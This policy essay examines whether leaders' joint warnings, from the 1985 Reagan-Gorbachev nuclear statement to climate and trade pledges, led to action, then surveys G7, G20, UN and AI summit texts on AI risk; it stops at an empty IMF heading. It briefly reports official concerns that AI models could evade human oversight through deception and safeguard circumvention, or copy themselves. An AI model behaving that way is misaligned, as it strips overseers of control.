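The best-known joint warning by rival leaders came on 21 November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, after meeting for the first time in Geneva, agreed in a joint statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of nuclear missiles. The European Leadership Network's *What is the Reagan-Gorbachev Formula?* credits the statement with paving the way for that treaty and for later cuts in long-range weapons. If that is right, the statement is the best precedent for those campaigning for world leaders to speak publicly about AI risk.

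### Geneva, 1985

Reagan had already used the sentence in public in April 1982, when his administration was worried about antinuclear protest in the United States and Western Europe, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Gorbachev wrote to him privately in March 1985 that nuclear war would be catastrophic for both sides. So each leader already had reason to think that the other feared nuclear war. In the same letter, according to Hunt and Reynolds's *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, Gorbachev warned that trust would suffer if either side spoke "as if in two languages", one in private and one for the audience. Issuing the sentence jointly and in public addressed this complaint, and it is close to what the theory of common knowledge recommends.

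Neither side had brought a draft. After dinner on the last evening, the leaders told their officials to settle the remaining differences, and the American diplomat Rozanne Ridgway and her Soviet counterpart Aleksandr Bessmertnykh negotiated until about six in the morning, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Their text also said that the two governments would not seek military superiority. It endorsed the principle of halving their nuclear arms, the idea of an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles (INF), and effective verification of whatever they agreed.

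Few people thought this was a breakthrough. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation holds a record of the talks in which Gorbachev says that claiming progress would distort the truth. An American official later called a plan to cooperate on fusion energy "the only tangible product agreed upon" at Geneva, according to ITER's *Conceived in Geneva, born in Reykjavik, baptized in Vienna*. The leaders also gave their publics different accounts. According to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), Gorbachev kept stressing the sentence about nuclear war, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had not given up his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles.

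Relations didn't improve steadily afterwards. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Reagan's hawkish advisers called this a publicity stunt, but Reagan wanted to reply that he shared the goal. The two superpowers' stockpiles peaked that year at about 70,000 warheads, according to Klein. In October the leaders nearly agreed at Reykjavik to enormous cuts, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to laboratories and Reagan refused. The White House then announced it would stop observing the limits of SALT II, an earlier arms control treaty the United States had never ratified.

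The breakthrough came in February 1987, when the Soviet leadership stopped insisting that every agreement depend on limits to SDI. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, under which their countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. They also repeated the sentence from Geneva, as the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* records. In July 1991 Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed START, which limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, as counted under the treaty's rules.

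### What else could explain the treaties

Hunt and Reynolds describe several causes that have little to do with the sentence. The Soviet Union was spending 20% to 30% of its economic output on its military, and Gorbachev told his advisers in October 1986 that it would lose a further arms race. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 had given him a sense of what nuclear war would be like. In Washington, the Iran-Contra scandal and his party's loss of the Senate had weakened Reagan, who needed a success abroad. Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, saw an opportunity in this and urged him to separate the issues. When a West German teenager landed a small plane in Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev used the embarrassment to retire about 150 senior officers.

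The INF Treaty also closely resembled an offer Reagan made in November 1981, four years before Geneva. He proposed that NATO cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its own, and Moscow refused. The main change by 1987 was that Moscow agreed, and the simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union had a different leader who urgently needed to save money.

The sentence also did not remove the fear that divided the two sides. Gorbachev worried that SDI, the planned shield in space, would let the United States strike first and survive the reply, not that Reagan considered nuclear war harmless. Reagan had signed a statement that nobody could win such a war and that his country would not seek superiority, but eleven months later Soviet officials still warned in briefing papers that SDI could give the Americans a decisive military advantage.

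There is a better case that the sentence helped Gorbachev at home. The Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, formally welcomed it as extremely important. If nobody can win a nuclear war, a state needs only enough weapons to deter an attack. Gorbachev called this idea "reasonable sufficiency" and used it to justify giving up more missiles than the Americans did. He might have found another justification, but an official who opposed the cuts now had to argue against a principle that both Gorbachev and the American president had endorsed.

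The National Security Archive gives more credit to the meeting than to the text. In its account, each leader learned what the other really feared, and the trust they built made the later treaties possible. Historians can't easily separate the effect of the meeting from that of the text, because the two leaders met and agreed on the text in the same three days. But if their conversations mattered most, a warning that a president reads out at home would probably achieve much less.

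Leaders also made unilateral statements in this period, with quicker results. In September 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, although neither statement was a treaty and neither side could fully check what the other did. Both presidents had named the weapons and could order their own forces to move them. They also feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its arsenal as it fell apart, so each had a reason to act even without the other's promise.

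### The same sentence in 2022

In June 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. China had already endorsed the sentence, so France and Britain were the only two of the five recognised nuclear powers that had not. The European Leadership Network criticised them for this, while conceding that the formula is trivial if taken literally. On 3 January 2022, the leaders of all five affirmed it together for the first time. They also called avoiding war between nuclear powers one of their "foremost responsibilities" (*Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States*, China Daily, 2022). *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz and Sam Nunn on P5 Statement* (2022) welcomed this as a foundation and added that leaders now had to give their governments instructions.

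On 24 February, 52 days later, Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Burroughs (2024), in *The Inadmissibility of Nuclear Threats*, treats this as the first of many nuclear threats over the following two years. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

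Putin could have made this threat without abandoning the sentence he had endorsed. He was counting on other governments to believe that sentence, since NATO would have less reason to stay out of Ukraine if its leaders thought they could win a nuclear war. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver dreads a crash and knows the other does too, but the one who seems more willing to risk it wins. Common knowledge of a danger can therefore help a government that wants to exploit other governments' caution.

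### "Inadmissible" at Bali

In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, met in Bali and declared that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The sentence appears in the G20's *Joint Statement—G-20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022), in a paragraph on international law that doesn't name Russia. Another paragraph records that most members condemned the war in Ukraine and that there were "other views". Three diplomats told Reuters that every member had approved the declaration (*G20 declaration says leaders deplore Russian aggression against Ukraine*, 2022).

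The wording had developed over the previous two weeks. On 4 November Xi Jinping called on the world to oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them, which was his first criticism, though a mild one, of Putin's nuclear rhetoric. Ten days later he and Biden opposed both specifically in Ukraine, according to the White House. But on 15 November China's foreign ministry praised Russia's "rational and responsible attitude" for restating that nuclear war must never be fought, which required no concession from Russia. *G-20 Majority Condemns Russian Nuclear Threats* (Bugos, 2022) records all three statements.

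Russia has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. William Burns, then director of the CIA, later said there had been a genuine risk of it in the autumn of 2022, according to NBC Chicago's *CIA director saw ‘genuine risk’ of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons*. In December 2022 he said that concerns raised by Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were "having an impact on the Russians", as The Tribune reported. This is unusually direct testimony, from an official with access to secret intelligence, that leaders' public words influenced a nuclear power. But Burns wanted Xi and Modi to keep speaking out, which gave him a reason to praise them.

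Burns told CBS News that Biden had also sent him to warn Sergei Naryshkin, Russia's foreign intelligence chief, of serious consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon of any kind. The timing also makes it hard to credit the G20. On 27 October, almost three weeks before the leaders adopted the Bali text, Putin had publicly denied that he was making nuclear threats and said that using such weapons in Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Xi and Modi may well have influenced him, but they could do so because Russia depended on Chinese and Indian trade. A declaration by countries that Russia didn't need would have had less effect.

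The ban on threats failed. Russia kept making them, and in November 2024 Putin approved a new doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The G20 leaders repeated the Bali sentence at New Delhi in 2023, which APLN's *Understanding the Value of ‘Inadmissibility’* takes as a sign that states wanted to reinforce the norm. But according to CND Salisbury's *G20 leaders affirm in Delhi*, which relies on private conversations, defence establishments in several nuclear-armed member states pushed for a narrower sentence that covered only Russia and Ukraine. Burroughs points out that the G7 leaders used a sentence of this kind in February 2024. If the campaigners' account is true, officials thought the general wording might one day restrict their own countries.

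### Climate

Governments have jointly acknowledged the danger of climate change for longer than almost any other shared danger. In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which more than 150 states signed at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, they called it "a common concern of humankind". They also set the objective of preventing "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but did not define "dangerous". The convention is a treaty, so it has a stronger legal status than any communiqué. Yet rich countries promised only to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, because the United States refused a binding target. As a group they met this aim, mainly because industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc, but American emissions rose by about a seventh.

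Seventeen years later, leaders quantified the danger. At L'Aquila in Italy in July 2009, the G8 recognised the scientific view that warming "ought not to exceed 2°C". So did the Major Economies Forum, a larger group that included China and India. But the G8 also wanted the world to halve its emissions by 2050, and the emerging economies wouldn't agree because rich countries had not said how much they would cut before then. The leaders had accepted the same limit without agreeing how to divide the cuts needed to keep to it, which is also why the Copenhagen conference failed to produce a treaty that December.

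Governments did repeat the 2°C limit in later agreements. It appeared in the Copenhagen Accord in December 2009, and governments adopted it as a formal goal at Cancún in 2010. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they strengthened it to "well below 2°C", with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. The European Union's environment ministers had adopted the limit in 1996, long before the leaders at L'Aquila took it up, but after 2009 no large emitter could easily call it a European idea.

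Emissions matched the statements much less closely. According to the annual *Global Carbon Budget*, the world emitted roughly 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992, 31 billion in 2009, 35 billion in 2015 and 37 billion in 2024. Emissions grew by about 2% a year from 1992 to the L'Aquila summit in 2009, continued at about that rate until the Paris Agreement in 2015, and have grown by less than 1% a year since.

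It is unclear how much the Paris Agreement contributed to the slowdown. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2023* estimated that the policies in force when governments adopted the agreement would have raised greenhouse gas emissions by 16% between 2015 and 2030, while the policies of 2023 would raise them by only 3%. But growth had already slowed in 2014, when China's coal use levelled off, and solar power became far cheaper over the same decade, partly because of subsidies that Germany and others had introduced long before Paris. The agreement also went beyond acknowledging a danger by requiring every government to submit a national target, report on its progress and submit a new target every five years.

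The G20's 2009 pledge on fossil fuel subsidies shows how much definitions and deadlines matter. At Pittsburgh, the leaders promised to phase out inefficient subsidies "over the medium term", without saying which subsidies were inefficient or when the medium term would end. In 2022, at Bali, G20 leaders were still promising to increase their efforts to implement the pledge. That year, as energy prices soared, governments spent more than $1 trillion subsidising fossil fuel consumption, according to the International Energy Agency.

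At Copenhagen, by contrast, rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020. They met the target two years late, in 2022, when the OECD counted $116 billion. Oxfam objects that much of this was loans and puts the real value far lower. Still, critics could calculate each year how much the rich countries owed, which nobody could do for the G20's promise on inefficient subsidies.

### The pledge against protectionism

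The financial crisis of 2008 confronted governments with a danger they all knew from the early 1930s, when countries raised tariffs against one another and deepened the Great Depression. When the G20 leaders first met, in Washington in November 2008, they promised not to raise new barriers to trade or investment for twelve months. In London the following April, they extended the promise to the end of 2010 and asked the World Trade Organization (WTO) to report publicly on whether they were keeping it. At later summits they renewed it until 2018.

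G20 members began breaking the pledge almost at once. The World Bank economists Elisa Gamberoni and Richard Newfarmer found in March 2009 that 17 of them had introduced 47 trade restrictions. By September, the monitoring project Global Trade Alert calculated that, on average, a G20 government had broken the pledge every three days. In June 2016 the WTO counted 1,583 trade restrictions that G20 members had introduced since 2008, of which they had removed only 387.

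But a count of measures gives a tariff on one chemical the same weight as a tariff on all imports. According to the WTO, the new restrictions affected at most about 1% of world imports in the first year. Hiau Looi Kee, Cristina Neagu and Alessandro Nicita concluded in "Is Protectionism on the Rise?" (2013) that higher tariffs and anti-dumping duties explained less than 2% of the fall in world trade during the crisis. The danger that had prompted the G20 leaders' promise never materialised, even though they constantly broke it in small ways.

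The pledge may have helped by assuring each government that a general tariff war wasn't coming. However, the economist Andrew Rose found in "The March of an Economic Idea?" (2013) that countries had not become more protectionist in recessions since the Second World War, so they might have held back in 2009 without any pledge. WTO rules already limited tariffs, and many companies depended on imported parts. Barry Eichengreen and Douglas Irwin showed in "The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression" (2010) that tariffs rose most in the 1930s in countries that kept their currencies tied to gold, which left them few other ways to support their economies. Most G20 governments in 2009 could lower interest rates and spend more instead.

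The G20 leaders' pledge to resist protectionism didn't survive once a large member stopped wanting it. President Trump imposed tariffs on steel and on Chinese goods in 2018, and at the Buenos Aires summit that December the leaders left out the pledge, which they had repeated for ten years. It gave the other members no way to enforce it against the United States.

### How often leaders keep summit promises

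Two research groups at the University of Toronto, one for the G7 and one for the G20, have tried to measure this systematically. After each summit, they list the commitments in the communiqué, often several hundred, and choose a few as priorities. Their analysts, many of them students, then look for evidence of what each member did about these priorities before the next summit. A member scores +1 if it fully or almost fully complied, 0 if it partly complied or its work is still under way, and −1 if it did nothing or did the opposite. The groups average these scores and convert them into percentages by adding one and dividing by two.

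Recent compliance reports give long-run averages of roughly three-quarters for the G7 and slightly over 70% for the G20. A government whose work is "in progress" on every commitment scores 50%, so a high average does not necessarily mean that leaders fully keep most of their promises. Members could average 71% by keeping 71% of their promises and ignoring the rest, or by fully keeping only 42% and partly keeping the other 58%.

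The scores are generous in other ways too. A government can earn full marks for a new programme or budget even if the problem gets worse, and a year is too short to see whether a policy lasts. George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels used a stricter method in a 1992 study of the economic summits from 1975 to 1989. They compared promises on matters such as growth and inflation with the actual results. The average score was only about 0.31, where 1 means the leaders fully kept a promise.

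Neither method can show that a promise caused anything. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in "Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) that states mostly keep their international agreements because they mostly agree to things they would have done anyway. Suppose a country already plans to spend $50 million on AI research, and its negotiators put a promise to fund AI research into a summit communiqué. The country will keep the promise, but the summit will not have changed its spending.

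The Toronto groups also score only commitments, which they define as promises of future action, so they would not score a declaration by G7 leaders that superintelligence threatens human survival.

### What the cases have in common

These statements had more effect when someone in power already wanted to act on them. Gorbachev needed a cheaper defence policy and could use Reagan's sentence to justify one, whereas Putin had no such need in 2022. Leaders can help an ally in another government by providing a phrase to quote, but they can't supply the motive to act. If nobody in Washington or Beijing wants to slow AI development, a joint warning will probably have as little effect as the one in January 2022.

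The texts that were followed by results also contained much more than a warning. The INF Treaty named the missiles to be destroyed and let inspectors watch their destruction, and the climate finance promise specified an amount and a target year. This fits the argument that leaders incur audience costs only if someone can tell that they have broken their word. But governments also accept specific terms more readily when they already intend to comply, so the terms may partly reflect existing willingness to act.

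Progress also took a long time. The first treaty came two years after the Geneva sentence, and Paris came six years after L'Aquila and twenty-three years after Rio. Campaigners who expect companies to build superintelligence within a few years can take little comfort from the climate precedent, even if they believe each step led to the next.

### The statements nobody remembers

All these cases are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders issue 100 joint warnings, and that 10 are followed by major action for reasons unrelated to the warning. Historians remember 9 of those 10, but only 5 of the other 90. Among the 14 remembered warnings, 64% were followed by major action, although the figure for all 100 is 10% and the warnings caused none of it.

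Many earlier statements about shared dangers have been forgotten, including two that few campaigners now cite. In 1927, delegates from fifty countries at the World Economic Conference in Geneva declared that it was time to stop raising tariffs, but within a few years most of their governments were raising them. In June 1973, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. Four months later, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert during a war in the Middle East. The American and Soviet arsenals also remained enormous.

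The bias can also work the other way, because a warning that prevents a disaster leaves little to remember. If the Bali declaration or Xi's remarks helped stop Russia from using a nuclear weapon, the only visible result is that Russia did not use one.

Comparing different occasions on which leaders used the same words avoids part of the problem, and the sentence about nuclear war makes this possible.

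| When | Who affirmed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 1982 | Reagan alone | Nuclear arms talks collapsed in late 1983 |
| November 1985 | Reagan and Gorbachev | The INF Treaty in 1987 and START in 1991 |
| June 2021 | Biden and Putin | Talks on nuclear stability, which the United States broke off after the invasion of Ukraine |
| January 2022 | The five recognised nuclear powers | Russia's nuclear threats seven weeks later |
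| November 2022 | Biden and Xi | China's arsenal grew from over 400 warheads to over 600 by mid-2024, on Pentagon estimates |

Deep cuts followed only one of the five statements. A joint statement may have worked better than the one Reagan made alone, but three later joint statements achieved little, and the one with the most signatories came just before the most serious nuclear threats in decades. The five cases suggest that circumstances mattered far more than the words did in 1985, above all that the Soviet leader was already looking for a way out of the arms race. But five cases are too few to prove that the words had no effect.

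## What have the G7, G20, IMF, UN and AI summits said about AI risk?

Since 2023, governments have agreed on about a dozen texts that mention the risks of AI, but they have no sentence about AI that they repeat word for word, as the nuclear powers do about nuclear war. The strongest wording that both the United States and China accepted comes from the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and acknowledges the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No agreed text from the G7, the G20, the IMF, the UN or an AI summit mentions human extinction.

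### Who writes the texts

The G7 consists of the United States, Canada, France, Japan, Italy, Britain and Germany, and the EU also takes part. It has no formal powers and mainly coordinates policy (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026). The country that holds the presidency each year drafts the communiqué. The members' sherpas then negotiate it for months, so the leaders usually settle only a few sentences. The G20 works much the same way, but its members also include China, Russia, India, Brazil and the African Union. Its finance ministers and central bank governors negotiate texts of their own.

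Finance ministers also set the direction of the IMF's work, through its steering committee, the International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026). At the UN, diplomats from 193 member states negotiate General Assembly resolutions. An AI summit has no permanent members, so the host government decides whom to invite. It also drafts a declaration and asks its guests to endorse it.

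The G7, the G20 and the IMFC normally adopt a statement only if no member rejects it. A member that dislikes a sentence can therefore refuse to accept the statement until that sentence is weakened. Suppose that, on a scale of strength from 0 to 10, nineteen governments would accept a warning of up to 8 and one would accept no more than 2. The communiqué would then contain a warning of strength 2. The negotiators know who objected, but a government outside the room can't tell whether the other nineteen were worried. A weak communiqué is therefore poor evidence that most governments think the danger is small.

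Governments can work around a member that objects in several ways. In April 2026 the IMFC failed to agree on a joint statement for the eighth time, which the Bretton Woods Project attributes to rivalry between the Fund's major shareholders. Its chair issued a statement in his own name instead, in which he acknowledged that "international cooperation is weaker" (Aljadaan, in *Chair’s Statement, Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC*). The United States, which holds the G20 presidency for 2026, similarly published a presidency statement at a meeting of finance ministers in September. Every participant except China supported it, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. The United States had also left South Africa off the guest list.

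South Africa had the opposite problem a year earlier, when the United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg. Envoys from the other members drafted a declaration without the Americans and kept language on climate change that the United States opposed. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reports that the White House called this shameful.

A group can write a stronger text if it leaves out governments that object. But the United States and China have the leading AI companies, and other governments most need assurance that these two will show restraint. A strong warning that either refuses to sign doesn't provide that assurance.

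### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the EU supported the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the summit, but many countries sent someone other than their leader. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice-minister for science and technology.

The declaration defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, together with some dangerous specialised systems. It identifies two sources of substantial risk, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It says the models' capabilities are hard to predict because people don't fully understand them. Governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration adds that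 catastrophic harm could be "either deliberate or unintentional".

The declaration commits governments to much less than this diagnosis might suggest, and doesn't require them to restrain any company. Governments resolve to identify the risks, understand them and, "as appropriate", act. They also agree to build a shared scientific understanding, accept that each country may regulate differently, and recommend a "pro-innovation" approach.

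Sunak went further in his own speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit. He said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, and he quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. At Bletchley, he promised to give people "peace of mind that we will keep them safe" (Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). The summit's declaration mentioned catastrophe but not extinction, which was probably a reasonable concession to get both China and the United States to agree to the same text.

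The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced the most specific warning so far. Ten leaders and the EU adopted a general declaration on the first day. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement about "severe risks". They warned that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and that a model might be able or inclined "to evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception". They also mentioned models that copy themselves without permission. These last two risks are ways people might lose control of an AI system, though the ministers didn't use that phrase.

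The ministers also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals by the next summit. This addressed a problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where players failed to prevent a catastrophe because they didn't know where it would start. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, each promised to set their own thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them.

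China took part in the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not sign their statement. The statement was more precise than the one from the previous summit, which China, one of the two most important signatories, had signed.

### Paris and New Delhi

The French government renamed the third event the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India in February 2025. About sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed its *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. The statement is mainly about access to AI, open development, jobs and energy use. In a short passage, the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. They then promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The statement contains no thresholds and no mention of severe risks or AI systems that evade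 oversight.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough to address harder questions of national security. Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. His speech suggests that the United States would have disliked a stronger statement, so its objection seems to have differed from Britain's. Some critics suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. But three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which is consistent with its stated concern about security.

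A government that saw only the list of signatories couldn't have told these positions apart. Both names were missing, and a missing name could mean that a government found the warning too strong or too weak. Campaigners who ask leaders to sign a joint text should therefore also ask for a public explanation from any leader who refuses.

At the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and Britain signed again, as did China. The declaration had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, according to Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026). The declaration's seven principles cover areas such as skills, energy efficiency, science and economic growth, and its proposed measures are voluntary. Its wording on safety is a weaker version of a phrase from the Bletchley declaration. In 2023 governments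 affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

People at the same summit spoke much more plainly. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) records a panel at which Mathias Cormann, the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said governments and companies should occasionally slow down or pause to test and audit AI systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called for a slowdown in the race towards superintelligence. He said governments had not brought one about because the United States relies on AI for its competitive power and the rest of the world does not fully understand how great the danger is. A public statement by leaders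 could address the second reason, but the text that 88 delegations endorsed in New Delhi didn't mention the danger.

### The G7, from Hiroshima to Evian

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders asked their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders welcomed the process's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists dangers for developers to look for before and after they release a system, including help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and "risks from models of making copies of themselves". The code is voluntary and addressed to developers, so it doesn't commit governments to anything, but seven leaders publicly endorsed a document that includes self-replication among the risks to test for.

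It also led the OECD to collect regular reports from developers on how they apply the code. Cormann said in New Delhi that 25 organisations in nine countries had submitted one. Any government can read the reports, so this is one of the few cases where a leaders' text on AI produced something that others could check. But the developers describe their own precautions, and reporting is voluntary.

The leaders' interest then moved towards the economy. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, they issued *AI for Prosperity*, a statement mostly about helping businesses and public services to adopt AI. A year later, at Evian in France, they included AI in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced, durable and resilient growth* (G7, 2026), which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. One paragraph refers to the rapid advance of frontier AI models and asks finance ministers and central bank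 governors "to further discuss emerging opportunities and potential risks" with supervisors, banks and technology companies, and to consider productivity and jobs. The G7's cyber experts are to share more information. The leaders did not mention loss of control, and gave none of the work to the institutes that test AI systems for it.

Fear of AI was nevertheless strong at Evian. The week before the summit, President Trump had told Anthropic to block foreigners from its most advanced models, citing national security. The other leaders discussed a scheme to restore access for "trusted partners", according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. One of the models, Mythos, finds flaws in computer code, and experts worried that attackers could use it to break into the systems it was supposed to protect.

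Macron told the meeting that regulation had become imperative and criticised the American restrictions. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the leaders not to cede their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". Macron also said that democracies had to cooperate to keep the most advanced models out of the hands of authoritarian regimes (Boursorama's *Les dirigeants du G7 s'engagent à renforcer leur coopération en matière d'IA*). The G7 thus saw the danger largely as the wrong people using a powerful model or the right people not getting it. The Chinese government would be unlikely to take this as an invitation to cooperate against a threat to everyone.

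### The G20

G20 leaders' declarations matter because China and Russia also sign them. In New Delhi in September 2023, the leaders promised a pro-innovation approach to AI that "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI". They listed concerns such as privacy, bias and human oversight. In their Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024, they took a similar approach but gave more attention to workers and inequality. Neither declaration warned of catastrophe, although most G20 governments had done so at Bletchley before the Rio summit.

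The emphasis has shifted further under the American G20 presidency. Before the G20's technology ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, 2026). The ministers agreed on a consensus statement and on the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The statement's six themes include pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property and investment in supply chains, but not safety (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026).

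The non-binding Carolina Principles call on countries to make rules sector by sector, avoid setting up new AI regulators, and consider what is lost by delaying a new product. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said all the G20 nations had endorsed the principles, including China and Russia. At the same event, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, advised governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm, but extinction would remain hypothetical until it was too late to regulate.

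Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, publicly disagreed. She cited a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled AI models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called for international standards and oversight. The EU still joined the consensus, and the agreed text does not mention Virkkunen's warning.

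The leaders are supposed to adopt the principles formally at their summit near Miami in December 2026, which was still to come when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in the second half of November. There was little reason to expect a warning from the summit. Sources quoted by Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, said that by July the United States had already cut back the G20's agenda and saw the summit mainly as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

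If the leaders adopt the Carolina Principles, it will become common knowledge that they have all publicly favoured light regulation, which is not what ControlAI hopes for. A minister who wants to set up a strict AI regulator will then have to explain why her country is departing from a text its leader approved.

### The United Nations

Unlike the other bodies, the General Assembly can vote, so a single government can't block a resolution. Sponsors still usually look for consensus, because a text that the most powerful states oppose has little effect.

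The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote in 2024. The United States proposed the first in March, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. It calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and warns that badly designed or malicious systems "pose risks that could hinder progress" towards the UN's development goals. The second, which China proposed in July and the United States co-sponsored, is about helping poorer countries build and use AI. Both resolutions cover only civilian uses. The two rivals supported each other's resolutions, but on subjects where neither had to make concessions.

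World leaders made a stronger statement in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact as part of the Pact for the Future. They recognised that emerging technologies were creating "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", and that people needed to keep oversight of technology. The statement covers all emerging technologies, so a government can accept it without believing that AI in particular is dangerous. Russia tried at the last moment to add a paragraph against interference in domestic affairs, but the UN General Assembly voted not to consider the amendment, whereas in the G20 Russia could have held up the whole text.

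The Compact also promised two new institutions, which the Assembly created in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other groups scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

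The panel may matter more for common knowledge than the resolutions, because it could narrow experts' disagreement about the danger. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay from late 2024, compares the task with that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Scientists first met to discuss global warming in 1980, governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and in 1995 it reported "a discernible human influence on global climate". The essay suggests that a consensus on AI "could be as simple as agreeing on what we don't know". It also says that AI presents a difficulty climate scientists never had, because companies hold most of the data about AI and employ most of the new experts.

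The UN appointed the panel's members less than two years after promising to create it, far less time than the IPCC needed. But the United States no longer supports the panel. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly approved the forty experts in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. A panel can still persuade governments even when domestic critics ignore it, as the IPCC has done. But the US government has said publicly that it doesn't accept this panel's authority, so other governments can't treat the findings as common ground with the United States.

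The Global Dialogue can't fill this gap, because its organisers designed it for exchanging views. Its two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion, which shows what some governments said but not whether the others agreed.

### The IMF

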